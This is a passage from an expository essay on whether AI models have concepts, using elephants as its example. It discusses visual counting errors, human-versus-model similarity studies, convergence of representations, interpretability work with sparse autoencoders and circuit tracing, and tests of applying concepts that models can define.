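"Four" is therefore still a much better answer. "Five" would become the better answer only if the visual evidence were wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Training on ordinary pictures rewards the network for recalling the number, but gives little reward for careful counting unless the counting is extremely accurate.

But if half the elephants have five legs, the same visual evidence is right 95% of the time and recall only 50%. This may explain why examples help. A prompt with many edited animals is evidence that unusual numbers are common, so a model that responds to it should improve greatly on edited pictures and get slightly worse on ordinary ones, as the largest Qwen3-VL did.

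The calculation doesn't justify all of the errors. A warning that some pictures have been altered should make a model expect unusual numbers and rely less on the usual one. Alzahrani and colleagues gave such a warning and told the models to count only what they saw. Most of the models made little use of the warning, and average accuracy on edited pictures rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

### How people handle the same conflict

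People also make mistakes by seeing what they expect to see, as when a proofreader misses a repeated word. On Vo and colleagues' benchmark, people working against a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so people in a hurry can get these pictures wrong too.

In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, however, people were right about 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones, although they saw each picture for only a few seconds. Each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, so these figures overstate how well one person would do. The small difference between them is more informative, because the researchers combined votes in the same way for both. When people were warned about altered pictures, their score on the edited ones rose only to 97.8%, so they seem to have counted whether or not they expected anything odd.

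### What the error implies about the concept

When a model answers "four" for an edited picture of a five-legged wolf, the mistake is some evidence that it has information about the kind of animal, which is part of what the inference test looks for. To give that answer, the model has to identify roughly what kind of animal it is and connect that kind with a fact about its body. A texture detector alone couldn't do this. The error is the opposite of the usual worry about image classifiers, which is that they detect grey skin or the outline of a trunk without connecting it to anything else about elephants.

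It is weak evidence, because the connection may itself be a shortcut. A model could link the general look of a four-legged animal to the word "four" without representing legs as parts that an individual can gain or lose. This link would give the right answer for almost every ordinary picture but not for the edited ones.

The error also bears on whether a model can combine concepts. Someone with the concept of an elephant can think of a particular elephant as having five legs or three, and accept that it is still an elephant. They take "elephants have four legs" to describe what is normal, which allows exceptions. A model that answers "four" whatever the picture shows is applying the norm to an elephant that breaks it. It failed to combine "elephant" with "five legs" from the picture, but it may still be able to represent a five-legged elephant, since it might describe one correctly if a sentence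 mentioned it.

For some models, this failure depends on the conditions. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B a finer view of the wolf, the model in one run listed five legs in its written reasoning and called this unusual. To do so, it needed information about how many legs such an animal normally has, but this time that information did not determine its answer.

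## Whether machines and people group things alike

Someone who has the concept of an elephant knows individual facts, such as how many legs elephants have, and also sees that elephants are more like rhinoceroses than teapots. A system's similarity structure is the pattern of which things it treats as alike and which as different. If people and separately trained networks all arrive at the same structure, one explanation is that they have learned the same concepts.

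### The odd one out

Psychologists measure how similar people find different objects by showing them three at a time and asking which is least like the other two. Given an elephant, a rhinoceros and a teapot, nearly everyone would reject the teapot, which counts as judging the two animals alike. Replacing the teapot with a hippopotamus makes the choice harder and reveals finer distinctions. The similarity of two objects is the proportion of trials in which people keep them together, across many different third objects.

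Many studies take their objects from THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. These can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so researchers collect judgements on a sample of them and fit a statistical model to the results. The model gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dimensions. The table shows how this might work with three dimensions.

| Object | Animal | Large | Grey |
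|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| rhinoceros | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| pewter teapot | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

To find the similarity of two objects, we multiply their weights on each dimension and add the results. This gives 3.3 for the elephant and the rhinoceros, and 0.3 for either animal and the teapot. Softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities, and the model predicts that people will reject the teapot 91% of the time. The fitting program looks for the weights that best predict people's choices. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it.

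Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to two models, now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. Each judged about 4.7 million triplets, the same ones that 12,340 people had judged in an earlier study. Du and colleagues chose to keep 66 dimensions for each model because the earlier study had found 66 in the human judgements, so the equal number is not a finding.

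| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the 66 dimensions predict (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible prediction, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions place in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
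| Dimensions that matter for a typical object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and technology. The human set also had dimensions for red, white and black, and for tubular and rounded shapes. Neither model had dimensions for particular colours, although Gemini had some for shape. But the models divided some categories more finely than people did. ChatGPT-3.5, for instance, had one dimension for wild animals and another for livestock, which would separate an elephant from a cow.

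Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and how human-like the models seemed depended heavily on the method. One method checks whether scenes that produce similar activity in a small region of the brain are also close together on the dimensions. By this method, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. When they instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures were 90% and nearly 100%. The fit was best in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places.

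The match between models and people also depends on whether researchers examine a model's answers or its internal states. For Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, the similarity structure of its answers correlated with the human structure at 0.70, but the structure inside the part that processes pictures correlated at only 0.42. Human-like answers to the odd-one-out question therefore do not show that every stage of a model organises objects as people do.

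### Objects known only from descriptions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* examined the internal states of models trained only to predict text. The researchers gave each model a list of descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as one of a large mammal with a trunk. LLaMA3-70B, the main model, supplied the right word for 79.5% of THINGS objects after one example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers treated the state from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the object.

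To check whether the model was simply matching descriptions to words, the researchers gave it an example that paired a description with the wrong word, then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong word. As they added correct examples about other objects, it gave the right word more often.

The model's representations predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Disagreement among people limits any method to about 67.7%. People had made these choices from pictures, so a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure people apply to what they see. The representations also predicted people's ratings of objects on scales such as the size or speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. The model did worst when people had chosen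 by colour or texture.

Ratings of words give a similar result. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people closely on properties such as emotion but less well on those that involve the senses or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the researchers linked this to its additional training on images. That training also seemed to help with touch.

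But adding pictures does not always make a model's similarity structure more human. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task with 128 THINGS objects to 77 models with public weights. Neither training on pictures nor the number of parameters made much difference. One of the best predictors of a human-like structure was instruction tuning, further training in which a model learns to follow requests. Because the researchers worked only from the models' answers, it is unclear whether this tuning improved the models' representations or made them better at answering the question as asked.

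### Teaching vision models what is alike

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues examined what vision models learn about similarity from classification and other kinds of training. Classification labels do not indicate which things are alike. The models usually placed closely related things, such as different breeds of dog, near one another, but were much worse at broad relationships. One classifier put lizards close to some plants and fruits, which resembled them in texture, colour or background.

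Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected this with a second round of training. They first adjusted the representations of a large model, trained on pictures and captions, to reproduce human odd-one-out judgements on THINGS. They then used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups and generate new triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another. Finally, they trained other vision models to match the teacher's probabilities for each triplet, so the new loss depended on the relative similarities between pictures. A penalty kept each model's weights close to their original values.

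The researchers tested the result on new judgements from 473 people. On triplets from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority between 36% and 57% of the time (chance is 33%). After the extra training, they all agreed with it between 66% and 69% of the time. A single person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the retrained models predicted the typical answer better than individual people did. The models were also less certain about the triplets that took people longer to judge.

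The change improved performance on other tasks. Given a single labelled picture of each category, the retrained models classified new pictures better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On natural photographs that often mislead classifiers, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. These results suggest that how a network generalises depends partly on which things it represents as similar. If a network represents lizards as similar to other animals, it can learn more about the category "animal" from one picture of a lizard.

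This is good evidence that training on a loss can produce a human-like similarity structure, but it doesn't show that networks find this structure unaided, because the human judgements supplied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more broadly trained model from 2025, did about as well on the new test as the better original vision models, but not as well as the retrained ones.

### Counting shared neighbours

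If varied training pushes networks towards one solution, they should come to resemble one another. Huh and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing models trained only on pictures with models trained only on text. The two kinds of model represent things with different lists of numbers, which researchers cannot compare directly. Researchers can instead give one model a set of pictures and the other the captions, then check whether the same items end up as neighbours in both.

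The table shows how this works with five made-up items and two neighbours for each.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | rhinoceros, boulder | rhinoceros, mouse | 1/2 |
| rhinoceros | elephant, boulder | elephant, mouse | 1/2 |
| mouse | rhinoceros, elephant | elephant, rhinoceros | 2/2 |
| boulder | rhinoceros, elephant | elephant, teapot | 1/2 |
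| teapot | boulder, mouse | mouse, boulder | 2/2 |

The score is the average of the last column. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours that the two models give item i, and there are n items:

score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here the score is 0.70, only 0.20 above the average score from choosing two neighbours at random from the four other items, which is 0.50. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items.

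Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and counted ten neighbours for each, so the chance score was about 0.01. They found that more capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, and took this as evidence that models are converging. But when Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama scored only 0.135, which means they shared on average between one and two neighbours out of ten.

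### Correcting for chance

Neighbour counts cover only the items closest to each item. Global measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, and they too had seemed to show convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can score higher on global measures without having more in common.

The first is width, the number of values a network uses to represent an item. Many global measures start from the covariances between each value in one network and each value in the other. Suppose the networks are unrelated, with widths d₁ and d₂, and each value is random with a variance of 1. The expected sum of the squared covariances over n items is then:

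d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

This is above zero even though the networks share nothing, and it grows with their width. The second reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so deeper networks have more opportunities to match by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then repeat the entire search for the best match. After many shuffles, they find a threshold c that chance alone rarely exceeds, and calculate:

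calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

Scores below c count as zero. If the observed score is 0.50 and shuffled captions often give 0.45, the calibrated score is only 0.09.

With this correction, the trend towards global convergence largely disappeared. Different models still gave items similar neighbours, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other. For elephants, this would mean that different models place the rhinoceros nearby, but not equally near.

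### Larger collections and newer models

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is as detailed as it seems. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, an elephant's nearest neighbours may include almost any large animal, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can reasonably choose another elephant in the same pose, while a language model can reasonably choose another caption about the same species, so their choices no longer match.

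Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, the agreement score between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLlama, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Chance agreement also falls as a collection grows, and 0.008 is still far above chance. Size alone does not explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is really agreement about broad categories.

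They also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Among the newer ones, models that scored higher on tests of science, general knowledge and reasoning were no longer more similar to DINOv2. The trend partly continued for tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Longer captions made vision and language models more alike, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions cannot fully explain the remaining differences.

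These findings are a serious problem for the claim that all models are approaching the same representation. They matter less for whether models share a concept of an elephant, since people can share that concept and still disagree about which of two photographs is more like a third. Comparing categories is more relevant, and Koepke and colleagues did this with ImageNet. When they averaged the pictures in each category, the similarity structures of vision and language models had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Vision and language models therefore agree on much of how categories relate.

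### The same links at different lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement mixed up two questions. Neighbour counts record only which items are linked, while the usual global measures also depend on how far apart the items are, so a fair comparison needs a global measure that ignores distance.

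One comparison used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into a single network. A tree of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the proportion of them that two models share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance, and more capable models generally shared more links. These scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the neighbour scores. The overlap in links therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

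The researchers then gave each shared link less credit when the two models disagreed about its length:

credit = exp(−|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ)

The lengths are relative to the overall spread of distances in each model. A smaller τ (tau) makes the test stricter. If the link between elephant and rhinoceros is 10% longer in one model than in the other, it gets a credit of 0.91 when τ is 1, but only 0.39 when τ is 0.1. On average, neighbour scores kept 86% of their value when τ was 1, 39% when it was 0.1 and 6% when it was 0.01. Spanning-tree scores fell by similar amounts.

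Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter test can only lower the score. The more important result is that the advantage of more capable models also shrank. They agreed more about which things belong together, but their advantage was much smaller for how far apart those things are. The study by You and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues, so the objection that such a small collection reveals only broad categories still applies.

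### Similar states before different outputs

Even if two models represent a question the same way, they may process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

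The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This fits poorly with the idea that models converge because they represent the world accurately. Mathematics was an exception, as the models were more alike on the easier problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

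These figures are weaker evidence for different reasoning than they appear. The late layers prepare a model's output, and the models divide text into different tokens, so their late layers could differ even if they had reasoned alike. Usama and Chang also did not calibrate their main measure, which is one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues found width inflates. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, because the average similarity of the trained models was only 0.612 in a separate comparison.

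In the same comparison, models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, higher than that of the trained models. Counting shared neighbours also gave the untrained models a higher score, 0.592 against 0.435. Networks of similar design that receive the same text can evidently have similar internal structures before any training. Similarity between trained models is therefore evidence of shared learning only if it exceeds what their design and input would produce without training.

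### From a shared structure to a shared concept

Shared data can also make models alike. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and many models learn from the same websites. Two models may both place elephants near lions because the animals have much in common, or because people photograph both on safari. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on different kinds of data share a structure, but say that it may reflect how human brains work or the conditions of life on Earth. They also separate the claim that models share a structure from the claims that the structure is accurate and that it is becoming more accurate. Counting shared neighbours directly tests only the first claim.

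When a language model groups things as people do, it could have picked up those groupings from what people write. The resemblance therefore does not show that any good learner would form the same concept from the world alone.

One similarity structure can also fit different things. If we know only that A and B are close together and equally far from C, A could be the elephant and B the rhinoceros, or the other way round. Adding more items usually removes the ambiguity. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which a program matched pictures to the names of ten categories using only the similarity structures of a vision model and a language model, with no examples of which picture went with which name. It got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A rich enough structure can help to identify which state in one model corresponds to which state in another.

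This still does not establish what either state is about. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have almost the same place among other words, close to those for "serpent" and "monster". Pictures of dragons have a similar place among pictures, even though there are no dragons. A model's state for "elephant" could likewise match the corresponding state in every other model, and the match alone would not show that elephants exist, let alone that the state refers to them.

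A difference in structure also does not show that a concept is missing. People disagree with one another about a third of the time in the odd-one-out task, yet we do not usually conclude that they have different concepts of an elephant. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compares language models' gaps in colour knowledge to those of people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. If a person who has never seen grey can have the concept of an elephant, a language model's lack of a dimension for grey is little reason to deny that it has the concept too.

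## Whether a model can use what it represents about elephants

A model can represent elephants as similar to rhinoceroses without using that information when it answers a question. An internal state functions as a concept only if the model's inferences and actions depend on it. Some researchers test this by changing the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Others ask the unaltered model to use one concept in several ways, such as defining it, recognising examples and producing new ones.

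### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

The human brain has cells that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) describes similar units, or neurons, in CLIP. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. A unit that detected only eight-legged outlines could not respond to the written word.

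The link between things and their names also caused errors. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the technical paper on this work, includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten labels in photographs often caused misclassifications too. Another neuron responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it.

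Someone with the concept of an elephant can tell an elephant from the word "elephant", although both bring the animal to mind. CLIP linked the two but often failed to distinguish them. Tests by Gavrikov and colleagues showed that newer models vary widely in this ability.

CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that the information was spread over many neurons, possibly as a direction.

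### Finding a direction for a concept

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change across the list. Because the directions a network uses to represent things can overlap slightly, it can represent many more things than it has neurons, and a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

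Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for directions in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small selection of directions. Let x be the activations, b a constant, d₁, d₂ and so on the directions, each of length 1, and f₁, f₂ and so on their strengths, which cannot be negative. The autoencoder approximates x as:

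x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Its training makes this quantity small:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for using directions. Suppose b is zero, x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The loss is therefore lower when it uses the single direction. If that direction is active whenever a text mentions elephants, researchers would call it an elephant feature.

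The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which about 65% never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions may have missed up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

Researchers name a feature by looking at what activates it, so the doubt Räz raised about the "aeroplane" unit applies here too. Templeton and colleagues tried to reduce this doubt by having another model rate how well each text matched a feature's name. Texts that strongly activated a feature matched its name well, but the match was worse when the activation was weak. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. It also responded to pictures, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

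The researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its subject comes up. An elephant feature could respond only to elephants and still miss many of them.

### Turning a feature up or down

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers set its strength and let the model continue. If f is the current strength and c the chosen one, the new activations are:

x′ = x + (c − f)d

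In the example with two numbers, raising the elephant feature from 5 to 50 moves the activations from (3, 4) to (30, 40), and setting it to zero moves them to (0, 0).

The earlier example of Claude identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge is weak evidence of a concept, because forcing up a feature merely associated with the bridge might have had a similar effect. Templeton and colleagues obtained more specific results with computer code. One feature responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes. When the researchers forced the feature's activation up on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the result correct code would have produced.

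Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers artificially increased this feature's activation while the model read code that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. This is better evidence of a concept, because changing the feature changed both the answer and the explanation as we would expect if the feature represents addition.

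The researchers often had to push features to several times their normal maximum. Such experiments show that a feature can control the output, but the model may not use it that way at ordinary strengths. Suppressing a feature that is already active is more informative, because any change in the answer suggests that the model was relying on it.

### Inferences that pass through a concept

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used both kinds of change to study inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by remembering a similar sentence.

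The researchers built a version of the model with some parts replaced by more interpretable features, and traced which features activated which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step inference.

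*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses a medical case from the same study that is closer to reasoning about a kind. The model read a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and other symptoms, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated a feature for preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder not named in the description, and that feature had activated others for the disorder's further symptoms. With the preeclampsia feature suppressed, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. Similarly, a model that used a concept of elephants could go from a description of a trunk and tusks to "elephant", and from there to the fact that elephants have long pregnancies.

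Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which traces individual neurons instead of replacement features, reports comparable circuits for 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. This makes it less likely that the two-step inference was an artefact of the replacement.

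In these experiments, the model passed part of the inference test, because its answer depended on an intermediate state that represented something the prompt did not mention. But the model had probably already learned every fact it needed during training. The test with the unfamiliar enzyme is harder, because the model would have to apply a new fact about mammals to elephants.

### Swapping the parts of a thought

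Evans held that a thinker who has concepts should be able to recombine the parts of a thought. Lindsey and colleagues tested something close to this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to and the language of the answer.

The researchers then changed one part at a time. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Parts taken from one prompt therefore worked in another.

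This is good evidence that the model can combine what it represents, though only over a narrow range. Opposites and synonyms of common adjectives are familiar, whereas Evans's condition covers every property the thinker has a conception of. The change to synonyms also required six times the normal activation. A test with elephants could insert the features for "elephant" from a sentence about a sleeping elephant into one about a hungry dog, then check whether the model draws the right conclusions about a hungry elephant.

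Some of the model's machinery was also specific to a language. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) reports a sharper division for two-step questions in five languages. It examines attention heads, the components that move information between words. The models used some heads for every language and others for particular languages. The overlap between two sets of language-specific heads is:

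overlap = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

The average was 0.017 for a Llama model and 0.057 for a Qwen model, where 1 would mean identical sets. A model could therefore represent elephants the same way in English and Chinese but use partly different mechanisms to draw conclusions about them in each language.

### Changing one fact without changing what follows

Someone who came to believe that elephants eat fish would stop calling them herbivores. Engineers can edit a fact stored in a language model, but the model may still answer related questions as if the fact had not changed. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) looks for the cause in GPT-2 Large, an early language model with 36 layers. In 100 two-step questions, the early layers mattered most for retrieving the initial fact, while a group of layers around the middle seemed to help combine facts. Standard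 editing methods usually change the early layers. An edited model could therefore give the new answer to a direct question without using it in an inference.

The opposite problem arises when researchers switch off part of a model and its behaviour stays the same. Queloz and Beckmann describe twenty searches for a part of GPT-2 that could do a task on its own. The searches found several such parts with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable. What researchers call "the Texas feature" is also a group of related features. A model that lost one elephant feature could therefore still answer questions about elephants by using others that carry the same information. For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann reject the assumption that understanding must be in one place in the network.

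### Defining a concept but failing to apply it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested models only by their answers, without examining their internals. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it had to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". Asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't, so it had the information it needed.

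The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then gave it three kinds of task:

- Classifying examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
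- Generating an example under extra conditions, such as a given theme or a required word.
- Editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

The failure rates in the table for generating and editing are the proportions of failures. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the proportion of wrong answers, so 1 means no better than chance.

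| Model | Classifying (1 = chance) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. Some of the failures in generating may be due to extra conditions in the tasks, such as having to illustrate two psychological biases while avoiding a third.

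A model could fail because it consistently applies a slightly wrong version of a concept, like someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. To test for this, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. The average inconsistency score was 0.22 on the same doubled scale, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

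In a broader test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct.

### When a test made for people works on a machine

Mancoridis and colleagues argue from these results that exams designed for people are not valid tests of whether language models understand. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. A few are enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, and a good exam has questions that expose each one.

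Suppose people misunderstand "elephant" in only two ways, with some applying it to any large grey animal and others only to African elephants. The table shows how someone with each interpretation would answer "Is this an elephant?", along with an error that a machine might make.

| Interpretation of "elephant" | Rhinoceros | Asian elephant | Apple labelled "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | no | yes | no |
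| any large grey animal | yes | yes | no |
| only African elephants | no | no | no |
| any elephant, or anything with the word written on it | no | yes | yes |

For people, the questions about the rhinoceros and the Asian elephant are enough, because only someone with the correct interpretation answers both correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. If H is the set of interpretations that people might have, and f* is the correct one, then a set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in H:

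f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S only if f = f*

S must also contain no unnecessary questions. The machine in the last row passes the keystone but is wrong about the apple. A keystone for people is guaranteed to work for machines only if machines have no ways of misunderstanding that people lack.

This argument is sound and applies to elephants as well as haikus. A model that correctly answers a school biology exam about elephants might still fail in ways that no pupil would. But the experiment is harder to apply to elephants, because it used a correct definition as the keystone and none of its 32 concepts was a category of object. A haiku has explicit rules, but people learn to recognise elephants without a definition, and a child who cannot define "elephant" may have the concept.

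### Objections to the failure rates

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concepts would not make. Their argument depends on people not failing in this way, but they did not give people the same test.

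The post's writer also criticises the researchers for doubling the error rates and for using posts from a Reddit forum to test psychological biases. The first complaint is fair for classification, where the doubled figure of 0.55 looks worse than an error rate of 28%. But the writer also halves the figures for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. The writer still regards the results as some evidence that the models generalise poorly.

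Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required models to classify examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This weakens the objection that one definition was too easy a test, but it does not replace a comparison with people.

### Newer models and rules they have just learned

The models in that experiment are several generations old. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) ran a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The test used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

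A model that had learned the rule should also be able to use it in other ways. The researchers asked models to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs followed it, create a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58% of them. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from about 88% to 38%. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the ordinary puzzles, at 63%, but passed all five tests about as often as Claude. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of 50 new puzzles.

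Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a system that understands the rule. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from a real gap between uses, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when they tested five uses once each, and in 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. Much of the problem was therefore ordinary unreliability, and a smaller part came from the change of use.

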